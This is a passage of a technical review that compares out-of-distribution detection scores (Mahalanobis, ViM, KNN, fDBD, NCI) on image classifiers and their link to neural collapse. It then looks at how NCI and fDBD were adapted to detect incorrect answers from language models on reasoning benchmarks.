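The first two terms on the right form a logit with weight vector w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and bias b_c = −½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c. If the features are normal with a shared covariance and all classes are equally common, these are the logits of the best possible classifier. The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax and does not affect the predicted class.

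The last term matters a great deal for detecting outliers. As a feature moves outwards along a ray, the logit grows in proportion to the feature's length, while the quadratic term grows with the square of that length. The Mahalanobis detector therefore eventually rejects the feature, even though softmax confidence approaches 1.

In the first section's example of three points in the plane, suppose that the class means lie at three times the weight vectors and that features spread around them with a standard deviation of 1. The typical feature A is then 0.30 from its class mean, the long off-axis outlier B is 9.43 away, and the short, well-aligned outlier C is 2.60 away. B is much farther out than any familiar feature, and C is farther out than about 97% of them. Distance therefore singles out both outliers, whereas the cosine flags only B and softmax confidence flags only C.

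This works well in two dimensions with a known covariance. In a real network, the detector has to estimate Σ, and Σ⁻¹ gives the most weight to the directions in which training features vary least, so small errors in those directions can dominate the score. The model also fits badly when familiar features differ greatly in length, which is the problem Mahalanobis++ addresses.

### Three parts of a centred feature

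To compare the scores directly, split the centred feature into three perpendicular parts: a component of size a along the predicted class's weight vector, a part s elsewhere in the span of the weight vectors, and a part r outside that span. Then

|u|² = a² + |s|² + |r|²

The logits depend only on a and s, so softmax confidence, the largest logit and the energy score do not depend on r. The cosine is a/|u|, so it falls when either s or r grows, and fDBD behaves similarly because it also divides by |u|. ViM measures r directly and compares it with the logits. Mahalanobis distance compares each part, including a, with its usual size, so an unusually large a increases the distance just as an unusually small one does.

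The table shows five invented features in a ten-class network whose weight vectors have length 1 and form an ETF. The class mean lies at a = 10, and familiar features have standard deviations of 3 in a, 2 in s and 3 in r. We treat s and r as single directions. ViM uses α = 10/3 and, for simplicity, takes r as its residual. In the last two columns, higher values indicate less familiar features.

| Feature | a | Length of s | Length of r | Cosine | ViM | Mahalanobis |
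|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical familiar feature | 10 | 2 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Same, twice as strong | 20 | 4 | 6 | 0.94 | 0.0 | 19.1 |
| Outlier outside the span | 10 | 2 | 10 | 0.70 | 23.3 | 12.1 |
| Outlier between two classes | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.68 | 2.6 | 14.3 |
| Weak outlier | 4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.94 | −0.1 | 4.3 |

No score based on logits can separate the outlier outside the span from the typical feature, since their logits are the same. ViM separates them by a wide margin, but its score changes much less for the outlier between two classes, whose residual is ordinary. Mahalanobis distance detects both outliers but is even larger for the strong familiar feature, so it rejects that feature too. The weak outlier has the same proportions as a typical feature, so the cosine and ViM miss it and Mahalanobis distance barely detects it. Its largest logit is only 4, which helps to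 detect it, and a length term like NCI's would also help.

ViM computes its main subspace from training features, not from weight vectors. Under full neural collapse, the centred class means and the weight vectors span the same space. But if the weight vectors point in different directions from the class means, ViM's residual can still be informative when the angle to a weight vector no longer is.

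### Direct comparisons

In the NCI paper, Liu and Qin compared the detectors on four convolutional networks. The table gives average AUROC over six outlier sets for the CIFAR networks and five for ImageNet. The ImageNet average for NCI is again the recalculated one.

| Detector | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 69.41 | 69.19 | 66.34 | 60.38 |
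| KNN | 92.18 | 93.63 | 80.63 | 82.55 |
| ViM | 91.88 | 92.17 | 77.60 | 84.44 |
| fDBD | 89.36 | 94.27 | 82.63 | 86.05 |
| NCI | 90.46 | 94.49 | 83.26 | 88.78 |

On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, KNN beat NCI on every outlier set, by 1.0 to 2.8 points. On the DenseNet trained on the same images, NCI had the higher average. The architecture or training run can therefore change which method does better on a small dataset.

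On the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, the scores differ in which outliers they detect well. KNN scored 94.24 on the house numbers of SVHN, compared with 85.05 for fDBD. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-100, KNN scored 60.59, compared with 75.83 for fDBD and 74.11 for softmax confidence. NCI scored between KNN and fDBD on both sets.

ImageNet gives a similar picture, and including pScore, NCI's angle term, shows where NCI's lead comes from.

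| Outliers | Softmax confidence | KNN | ViM | pScore | NCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 72.09 | 62.57 | 65.54 | 66.81 | 73.90 |
| NINCO | 79.95 | 79.64 | 78.63 | 80.20 | 83.46 |
| iNaturalist | 88.41 | 86.41 | 89.56 | 92.67 | 96.95 |
| Textures | 82.43 | 97.09 | 97.97 | 91.87 | 96.63 |
| OpenImage-O | 84.86 | 87.04 | 90.50 | 90.51 | 92.98 |

KNN and ViM did best on Textures, whose images mostly show surfaces without a clear object, and both did worse than softmax confidence on the two near-OOD sets. The average for pScore was 84.41, almost the same as ViM's 84.44, so on this network the angle to the weight vector was about as useful as ViM's combination of residual and logits, and NCI's lead over ViM came from its length term.

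Liu and Qin also added the length term to KNN, which raised the average from 82.43 in their own run to 85.37 (they print 86.37, but the five values average 85.37). This slightly overstates KNN's performance, because they report the best of four values of α. NCI was still 3.4 points ahead, whereas pScore had led plain KNN by 2.0, so the length term helped pScore more than KNN. The difference was largest on SSB-hard, where the term added 7.1 points to pScore and 1.7 to KNN.

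The NCI paper attributes the method's advantage over KNN to class-specific information. NCI compares a feature with the class that the network predicts, while KNN compares it with nearby training features of any class. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of class information. A version of KNN that searched only within the predicted class would test this directly.

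The fDBD paper has its own comparison on four far-OOD sets per network, again with average AUROC.

| Network and training data | Mahalanobis | ViM | KNN | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 86.99 | 94.05 | 94.15 | 94.20 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 87.72 | 94.91 | 96.55 | 96.19 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 55.17 | 85.93 | 85.01 | 89.26 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | not tested | 92.77 | 91.76 | 92.89 |

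The three newer detectors were nearly tied on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, fDBD led on three sets but scored 92.12 on Textures, where KNN and ViM both scored about 97. It is unclear whether fDBD or ViM ranks higher on the transformer, because the four values printed for ViM average 93.1, not 92.77.

Contrastive training should suit KNN because it organises features by similarity. On ImageNet, KNN gained more from it than fDBD did, but fDBD still scored higher, with 92.84 against 90.91 for KNN. On CIFAR-10, KNN scored 97.86 and fDBD 97.60.

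Results for the Mahalanobis detector vary too much between papers to support firm conclusions. With a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and SVHN as outliers, its AUROC was 95.67 in the fDBD paper and 66.56 in the NCI paper, which took the figure from OpenOOD. Lee and colleagues' full method perturbs each image slightly and combines distances from several layers, so differences in implementation may explain much of the gap.

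### Speed

In Liu and Qin's tests, NCI took 0.54 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, ViM took 0.70 and KNN took 1.95. On ImageNet, NCI took 6.84 milliseconds, ViM took 9.55 and KNN took 10.31, and the fDBD paper lists 35.83 for Mahalanobis distance. The ImageNet times for KNN and Mahalanobis distance come from the original KNN paper, so differences in hardware could have affected them.

Speed is a weak reason to prefer weight vectors to KNN, because KNN can use a small sample of the training features. With a random 1% of the ImageNet training features and k reduced from 1,000 to 10, Liu and Qin list a time of 7.04 milliseconds for KNN, the same as for softmax confidence in that table. The average AUROC fell only from 85.01 to 84.59. However, storing 1% of the features takes about 26 million numbers.

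### The 22-score benchmark

Testing a few networks is not enough to tell when one kind of score is preferable. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on 280 VGG-13 networks trained from scratch and 40 fine-tuned vision transformers. The training data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and SuperCIFAR-100, which groups the CIFAR-100 classes into 20 broader ones. The VGG-13 networks, most of which came from an earlier project, were trained in one of three ways: with ordinary cross-entropy, with a loss that mixes in the correct label when the network's learned confidence is low, or with an extra class for abstaining.

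The outlier sets were sorted into near, medium and far using four measures of distance between image collections in the feature space of CLIP, a separate model trained on images and text. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 was near, SVHN was medium, and Textures was far. For networks trained on TinyImageNet, SVHN was the only far set.

To compute AUGRC, the main metric, the researchers accept test images one by one in order of their score and average the share of all images that are accepted failures. A lower AUGRC is better. In the outlier tests, the only failures are outliers, because the researchers left out familiar images that the network misclassified. AUGRC then falls linearly as AUROC rises, so detectors rank the same under both metrics on any one test set.

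The researchers ranked the scores across datasets and training runs and tested which differences were significant. Instead of naming one winner, they report a top group, which contains the best-ranked score and in which no two members differ significantly. These are the scores that appeared in top groups most consistently:

| Outliers | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Near | energy, largest logit, often NNGuide | no consistent winner; ViM, PCA error, Mahalanobis++ and others |
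| Medium | cosine with the weight vectors, fDBD, energy | kernel PCA error, on three of four datasets |
| Far | cosine with the weight vectors, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, ViM's residual alone, ViM |

NNGuide multiplies an input's energy score by the cosines between its feature and the nearest stored training features, each weighted by that training feature's energy. PCA error is the length of the part of a feature that lies outside the main training directions, divided by the feature's total length. The kernel version applies a nonlinear transformation first. pNML estimates how easily refitting the last layer to the new input could change the prediction. The benchmark's 22 scores did not include plain KNN, so it cannot show whether KNN performs better than NCI and fDBD.

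Among the VGG-13 networks, the best score depended on how far the outliers were from the training data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute this to far outliers with unusually long features, which can have large logits even when they are poorly aligned with the weight vectors. The split into three parts suggests another possibility, that the features of far outliers have a larger part outside the span of the weight vectors, which increases their angle to those vectors but leaves the logits unchanged.

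Another of their experiments counts against that second explanation. They removed the part of each feature outside the main training directions before computing the score. If that part distinguished outliers, removing it should have made the angle scores worse. But on VGG-13, the cosine and fDBD scores improved in 70–80% of comparisons, which suggests that the removed part was mostly noise. Mahalanobis distance improved in 50 of 64 comparisons, as one would expect if errors in low-variance directions had been harming it, but it still did not enter a top group.

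### Alignment in the two kinds of network

The benchmark's measure of self-duality compares the matrix W of weight vectors with the matrix M of centred class means:

mismatch = 2 − 2 Tr(WM) / (|W||M|)

Here |W| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W, and |M| is defined the same way. If all weight vectors have the same length and all centred class means have the same length, the fraction is the average cosine between a weight vector and its centred class mean. The table converts the mismatch to an angle under this assumption.

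| Training data | VGG-13 mismatch | As an angle | Transformer mismatch | As an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 10° | 1.27 | 69° |
| SuperCIFAR-100 | 0.05 | 13° | 1.09 | 63° |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.13 | 21° | 0.85 | 55° |
| TinyImageNet | 0.03 | 10° | 1.13 | 64° |

The transformers' features still clustered by class. The ratio of their within-class spread to their between-class spread was only about 1.5 times that of VGG-13 on the three CIFAR versions, though it was 18 times as large on TinyImageNet. The main difference is that the transformers' weight vectors did not point at the clusters.

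The random starting values of the last layer may be responsible. Fine-tuning usually begins with a new, random last layer, and a short run may leave much of it unchanged. The benchmark's measurements fit this explanation. The cosines between pairs of transformer weight vectors had a standard deviation of 0.036 to 0.045. For random vectors with 768 entries, the feature size of a standard ViT-B/16, the cosines would have a standard deviation of 0.036. If the explanation is correct, class means would be better reference directions than weight vectors in these networks. The benchmark did not test this, because its version of CTM uses the weight vectors.

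Residual scores don't require the weight vectors to point in particular directions, which helps explain their success on the transformers. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that pretraining on ImageNet leaves these networks with no empty directions for outliers to occupy. Residuals can still detect outliers if pretraining assigned some directions to things that the fine-tuning images do not contain, because an outlier that activates those directions will have a large residual relative to the fine-tuning data.

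### NCI and fDBD in less aligned networks

In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's VGG-13 results, NCI and fDBD tended to be competitive in the less aligned networks, while the plain cosine did best in the most aligned ones. If alignment makes weight directions useful, NCI and fDBD should instead do best in the most aligned networks.

This finding concerns how the detectors rank relative to each other. A top group includes a limited number of detectors, and under exact collapse NCI's angle term, fDBD and the centred cosine all rank inputs identically. In less aligned networks, NCI and fDBD could enter more top groups because the plain cosine drops out, even if their own accuracy also falls. The finding also does not extend to the transformers, where the mismatch is far larger and neither NCI nor fDBD was among the leading detectors.

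To explain fDBD's results, the researchers argue that a class mean can lie close to a decision boundary when it differs from the weight vector. In that case, they say, fDBD measures the true margin, while a score based on class prototypes measures only closeness to a misleading centre. This explanation does not fit their comparison well, because their cosine score uses the weight vectors as prototypes. They also use the symmetry of the weight vectors to simplify fDBD's sum of distances to a multiple of w_ŷ·h. But w_ŷ·h is also the numerator of the cosine score, so this simplification cannot explain why one score beats the other.

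Centring is a more likely cause. The benchmark's cosine uses the raw feature, whereas NCI and fDBD subtract the global mean. If the weight vectors have different components along the global mean, the raw cosine shifts by a different amount for each class, even when the features are equally typical. Under exact alignment, the weight vectors lie in the space spanned by the centred class means, which often makes these shifts smaller.

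Some mismatch between weight vectors and class means is also normal in a good classifier. By the Gaussian formula, the best weight vector for a class with centred mean m is Σ⁻¹m, up to a shift shared by all classes. This vector points along m only if the spread is equal in all the relevant directions. With m = (1, 1) and variances of 1 and 4, the weight vector is (1, 0.25), which is 31 degrees from m. It turns away from the noisier direction because that direction separates the classes less reliably.

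The evidence also depends heavily on one dataset. CIFAR-100 had by far the largest mismatch among the VGG-13 networks, and it is where fDBD stood out, but unlike the other datasets it has many closely related classes. The link between collapse measures and detector rankings remained significant for all four groups of networks after the researchers controlled for classification performance, and for three of the four after they also controlled for the training dataset. These results support a general link between feature geometry and detector rankings, but they do not show that mismatch is why NCI and fDBD rise in the rankings.

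### ImageNet networks and predicting the best detector

The ranking changed again when Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested 47 pretrained ImageNet networks. Mahalanobis++ was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other, while the original Mahalanobis distance was best in 6%. Normalising the features had also helped on the smaller datasets, in 93% of VGG-13 cases and 61% of transformer cases, but Mahalanobis++ rarely reached the top group there. Müller and Hein found that feature lengths vary greatly in ImageNet networks, so removing length may matter more for these networks.

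Because no detector is best in every case, a developer would like to choose one using only measurements of the trained network. The researchers used the VGG-13 results to train a predictor that takes the eight collapse measures and returns a shortlist of scores, then applied it to 56 ResNet-18 networks. The table shows the regret, which is how much worse the AUGRC was for the best score on the shortlist than for the best of all 22 scores.

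| Outliers | Always the cosine with the weight vectors | Random shortlist | Predicted shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.08 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| Medium | 3.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Far | 2.57 | 1.43 | 0.50 |

The cosine with the weight vectors was the strongest single choice, and the predicted shortlists had 55–80% less regret than it did. But each shortlist contained about eight scores, and the regret counts only the best of them. A random shortlist of the same size achieves more than half of the reduction, and the collapse measures account for the rest. The developer still has to pick one score from the shortlist without knowing which is best.

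The prediction also worked only between similar convolutional networks. On the fine-tuned transformers and the 47 ImageNet networks, a random shortlist did about as well as the predicted one. For classifiers trained on top of frozen self-supervised networks, the prediction failed on far outliers.

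## The same scores applied to language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, its last layer computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, so the model is also a classifier with one class per token. Liu and colleagues, who include the two developers of NCI and fDBD, adapted both detectors to flag hallucinations, by which they mean any incorrect answer.

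### Uncertain answers instead of unfamiliar inputs

An image network has no correct label for an outlier, but a language model's vocabulary contains the tokens of the right answer, and the question may be ordinary. One question in CommonsenseQA (CSQA), a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, asks where a revolving door also serves as a security measure, and the options include a bank and a library. The detector has to judge the answer, regardless of whether the question resembles the training data.

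For language models, AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. This is closer to finding misclassified images than to finding outliers. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed softmax confidence for both tasks.

Liu and colleagues argue that both tasks amount to measuring the model's uncertainty, but the tasks require different responses to ambiguity. An image detector should accept an ambiguous photograph of a training class, whereas a detector for a language model should flag the result when the model is uncertain between two answers.

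### A neutral point in place of the training mean

NCI and fDBD both use the global mean of the training features. For a language model this is impractical to compute, because the training text is enormous and often private. Liu and colleagues replace the mean with the point where the logits vary least across the vocabulary. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the weight vectors, b the list of biases, and P the matrix that subtracts the average from a list of numbers. The point minimises |P(Wh + b)|², which gives

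h* = −(WᵀPW)⁺ WᵀPb

where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, a generalisation of the ordinary inverse. Suppose the feature is a single number, and three tokens have weights 1, 0 and −1 and biases 0.4, 0 and 0. Then h* is −0.2, where the logits are 0.2, 0 and 0.2. No value makes all three equal, but these are closer together than the 0.4, 0 and 0 at the origin.

Neural collapse motivates this choice, since in a collapsed network all logits are equal at the global mean. Many language models, including Llama-3.2-3B, have no biases in the last layer, so h* is the origin and the scores become

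NCI = w_ĉ·h / |h|

fDBD = average of cos(w_ĉ − w_c, h) over the alternative tokens c

where ĉ is the token with the largest logit. This version of NCI has no length term.

NCI is now the largest logit divided by the feature's length, and that length may not vary much. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) explains that current models typically normalise the feature just before the last layer. One common method, RMSNorm, divides the feature by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. If these factors were all equal, every feature would have practically the same length, and NCI would rank features just as the largest logit does. The 2026 comparison has no largest-logit baseline, so it doesn't show whether dividing by length helps.

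### Choosing the alternatives for fDBD

The original fDBD averages the distances to the boundaries with all other classes. Llama-3.2-3B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, according to Liu and colleagues, and most of them make no sense at any given point in a sentence. Distances to such tokens tend to be large whether or not the model is certain, so they may dilute the signal. Liu and colleagues therefore average over only the k tokens with the highest logits after the top one. On CSQA, the choice of k had a small effect:

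| k | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68.64 |
| 10 | 68.76 |
| 100 | 69.18 |
| 1,000 | 69.24 |
| 10,000 | 68.87 |
| 100,000 | 68.26 |
| All | 68.15 |

Using only the runner-up works slightly better than using the whole vocabulary, whereas on images, detection improved as Liu and Qin included more boundaries. This may be because an image detector should still accept a familiar image that lies close to one boundary, while for a language model, closeness to the boundary between two answers is a warning sign.

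### Averaging over the answer

Both scores apply to a single token, so Liu and colleagues average them over all the tokens of an answer. Their main baseline is perplexity, which is e raised to the negative average log-probability of the generated tokens. Higher perplexity means less confidence.

The two kinds of average can rank answers differently. Suppose only two tokens are plausible at each step, so the probability depends only on the gap between their logits. One ten-token answer has a gap of 10 at nine steps and a tie at the other, perhaps between two synonyms. Another has a gap of 4 at all ten steps. The answer with the tie has a higher perplexity, 1.07 compared with 1.02, so it is less certain by that measure. But its average gap is also larger, 9 compared with 4, so it is more certain by fDBD, which tracks the average gap if feature lengths and distances between weight vectors are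 constant.

Gaps of 4 and 10 correspond to probabilities of 98.2% and 99.995%, which contribute almost equally to perplexity. Averaging gaps therefore gives more weight than perplexity does to differences between confident steps, and less to a single uncertain step. This helps if the uncertainty is about wording, but hurts if that step determines the answer.

Language models often sample tokens according to their probabilities, while both scores are based on the most likely token. Liu and colleagues expect any mismatch to be brief, because an unlikely token soon leads the model into uncertain states, which the scores reflect. They tested sampling temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, where higher values mean more randomness. On CSQA, average AUROC ranged from 66.0 to 67.9 for NCI, 68.2 to 69.3 for fDBD, and 62.1 to 63.5 for perplexity. Scoring the sampled token instead of the most likely one changed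 NCI's average by at most 0.23 points.

This small change is weak evidence that the scores recover from mismatches, because the two tokens are usually the same. In Liu, Hou and colleagues' experiments, sampling picked the most likely token in 96.3% of steps at temperature 0.2 and 77.6% at temperature 1.0.

### Results on reasoning questions

The main tests used 1,221 questions from CSQA, 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 254 multiple-choice algebra problems from AQuA. The prompts contained worked examples, so the models wrote out their reasoning before a final answer. The models always generated the most likely next token. Liu and colleagues selected k using part of each training set.

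The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B. SelfCheckGPT generates three more answers and checks whether they contradict the original.

| Score | Llama, CSQA | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, AQuA | Qwen, CSQA | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 63.23 | 69.63 | 72.85 | 61.94 | 71.54 | 71.66 |
| Largest softmax probability | 66.01 | 73.90 | 66.02 | 49.90 | 50.00 | 50.83 |
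| SelfCheckGPT | 64.18 | 74.29 | 66.01 | 60.18 | 76.22 | 70.90 |
| NCI | 66.07 | 76.32 | 74.41 | 71.60 | 75.83 | 78.19 |
| fDBD, all tokens | 68.15 | 75.59 | 75.80 | 71.50 | 77.19 | 77.08 |
| fDBD, selected k | 69.24 | 76.36 | 76.20 | 72.47 | 77.19 | 78.22 |

With selected k, fDBD beat perplexity by 3 to 11 points. NCI's lead over the best simple baseline was sometimes negligible, for example 0.06 points on CSQA with Llama. The AQuA results are imprecise because, with 254 questions, an AUROC near 75 has a standard error of about three points if half the answers are correct.

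Liu and colleagues tested two other methods that compare several answers, and fDBD with selected k beat all three in every column. SelfCheckGPT came closest and slightly outperformed NCI on GSM8K with Qwen. Using ten samples instead of three raised SelfCheckGPT's AUROC on AQuA with Llama only from 66.01 to 66.52. Liu and colleagues suggest that comparing answers is hard in reasoning tasks because correct solutions can take different routes. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, while fDBD increased the time per token only from 31.94 to 32.71 milliseconds.

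NCI and fDBD also did well on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. With Llama-3.2-3B, NCI reached 68.17 and fDBD 67.83, compared with 63.78 for perplexity. Another language model labeled the answers as correct or incorrect.

On the larger Qwen-3-32B, fDBD scored highest on all three reasoning datasets. On GSM8K, it reached 80.60, compared with 76.86 for perplexity and 75.75 for NCI. One possible reason NCI fell behind perplexity is that all the weight vectors share a component, which affects NCI but not fDBD or the token probabilities.

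Some of the baselines look too weak. On Qwen, the largest softmax probability had an AUROC of exactly 50.00, no better than guessing, even though it uses the same probabilities as perplexity when the model always picks the most likely token. A constant score would give the same AUROC, so this baseline may not have worked properly.

P(True), which prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is correct, scored 47.73 on CSQA and 51.02 on GSM8K with Llama-3.2-3B. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, tested the same idea on the same model and got averages of 68.46 on question answering and 75.84 on mathematics. The two evaluations used different datasets and labels, but the gap is large enough to suggest that implementation matters.

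### Can neural collapse explain the results?

Liu and colleagues also computed NCI with the empirical mean of features from the CSQA training set. This version's AUROC was 62.79, below those of perplexity (63.23) and NCI with the neutral point (66.07). We can't infer from this how the true global mean would do, because CSQA is a tiny and unrepresentative part of a language model's training data.

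The formula suggests that this mean did poorly because NCI subtracts the token's logit at the mean. That logit is probably larger for tokens that are common in CSQA answers, so those tokens get lower scores whether or not the answer is right.

Full collapse is impossible in any case. A simplex ETF, the symmetric arrangement of class means under collapse, can have at most one more class than there are feature dimensions. Llama-3.2-3B has 3,072 dimensions and over 128,000 tokens, each of which is a class. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) add that tokens differ greatly in frequency, training stops long before the error reaches zero, and the same context can precede different tokens. For example, over half of the texts in TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, open with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows that phrase only about three quarters of the time.

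Averaged over identical contexts, the gradient of the loss with respect to the feature is

Σ_c (p_c − q_c) w_c

where p_c is the predicted probability of token c and q_c is how often it actually follows. The pull disappears once the predictions match these frequencies. The feature then generally lies between the weight vectors of the plausible tokens instead of along one of them.

Wu and Papyan trained language models of 3.4 to 205 million parameters on TinyStories. With larger models and longer training, the features that precede the same token clustered more tightly around their mean, and the means for different tokens spread more evenly over a sphere. But the alignment between these means and the weight vectors, which NCI's derivation depends on, did not appear to improve.

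In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) found a large spread among features for the same next token in 14 pretrained models. Differences between contexts that precede the same token accounted for 79–91% of the variance in features in 13 of the models and 69% in the other. Abrahao argues that this spread stores information about the context and that further training would not remove it. Abrahao also proves that the features for a category of two tokens cannot collapse if the context affects which of the two comes next. Their minimum spread is proportional to how much information the context gives about which of the two it will be.

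NCI can work without collapse. When a model is nearly certain of the next token, one logit must be much larger than the others, which usually puts the feature closer to that token's weight vector and further from the decision boundaries. The results on language models therefore support using logits and angles to measure uncertainty, but they provide little evidence about whether collapse makes those measures work.

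### Short answers, confident errors and outside tests

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where answers are often only a few tokens long. Averaging over so few tokens makes a steady difference in confidence hard to see. Both scores also require access to the model's features and last layer. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) avoids such internal signals because many language models do not expose them.

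Uncertainty measures cannot detect wrong answers given with high confidence. *CrossHallu* (2026) reports signs that confident wrong answers were more common than uncertain ones in the models it tested.

Liu, Hou and colleagues found the same limit when they used a squared version of NCI to change a model's answers. At each step, their method moves the features in several late layers slightly in the direction that raises the score. This can be less effective on confident errors, because raising the score may reinforce them. With Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy over four datasets rose by 2.6 points overall and by 14.4 points among the 5% of answers with the lowest softmax confidence. Guiding the features by softmax confidence also helped on a Qwen model, though usually less, so the benefit is not specific to the angle.

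The squared score's performance as a detector depended heavily on the model. On AQuA, its AUROC was 50.3 with Llama-3.2-1B and 76.5 with Qwen-2.5-3B. Most of this team also worked on the original adaptation, so these results are not an independent test.

OpenHalDet, an independent benchmark, compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets but does not include NCI or fDBD. Its results show why broader tests are needed. Perplexity scored 64.48 on science problems with Llama-3.1-8B but only 51.30 with Llama-3.2-3B. Detectors trained on a model's hidden states often scored higher than perplexity. SAPLMA, for example, averaged 76.04 on question answering with Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 71.24 for perplexity. Liu and colleagues compared their scores only with methods that need no training.

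Answer length is another possible confounder. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested other outlier scores on language-model features and found that matching spam and normal messages by length lowered one score's AUROC for spam from 91.9 to 53.0. Harder mathematics problems tend to need longer solutions, so length could also account for part of the AUROC on GSM8K. Comparing correct and wrong answers of similar length would test this.
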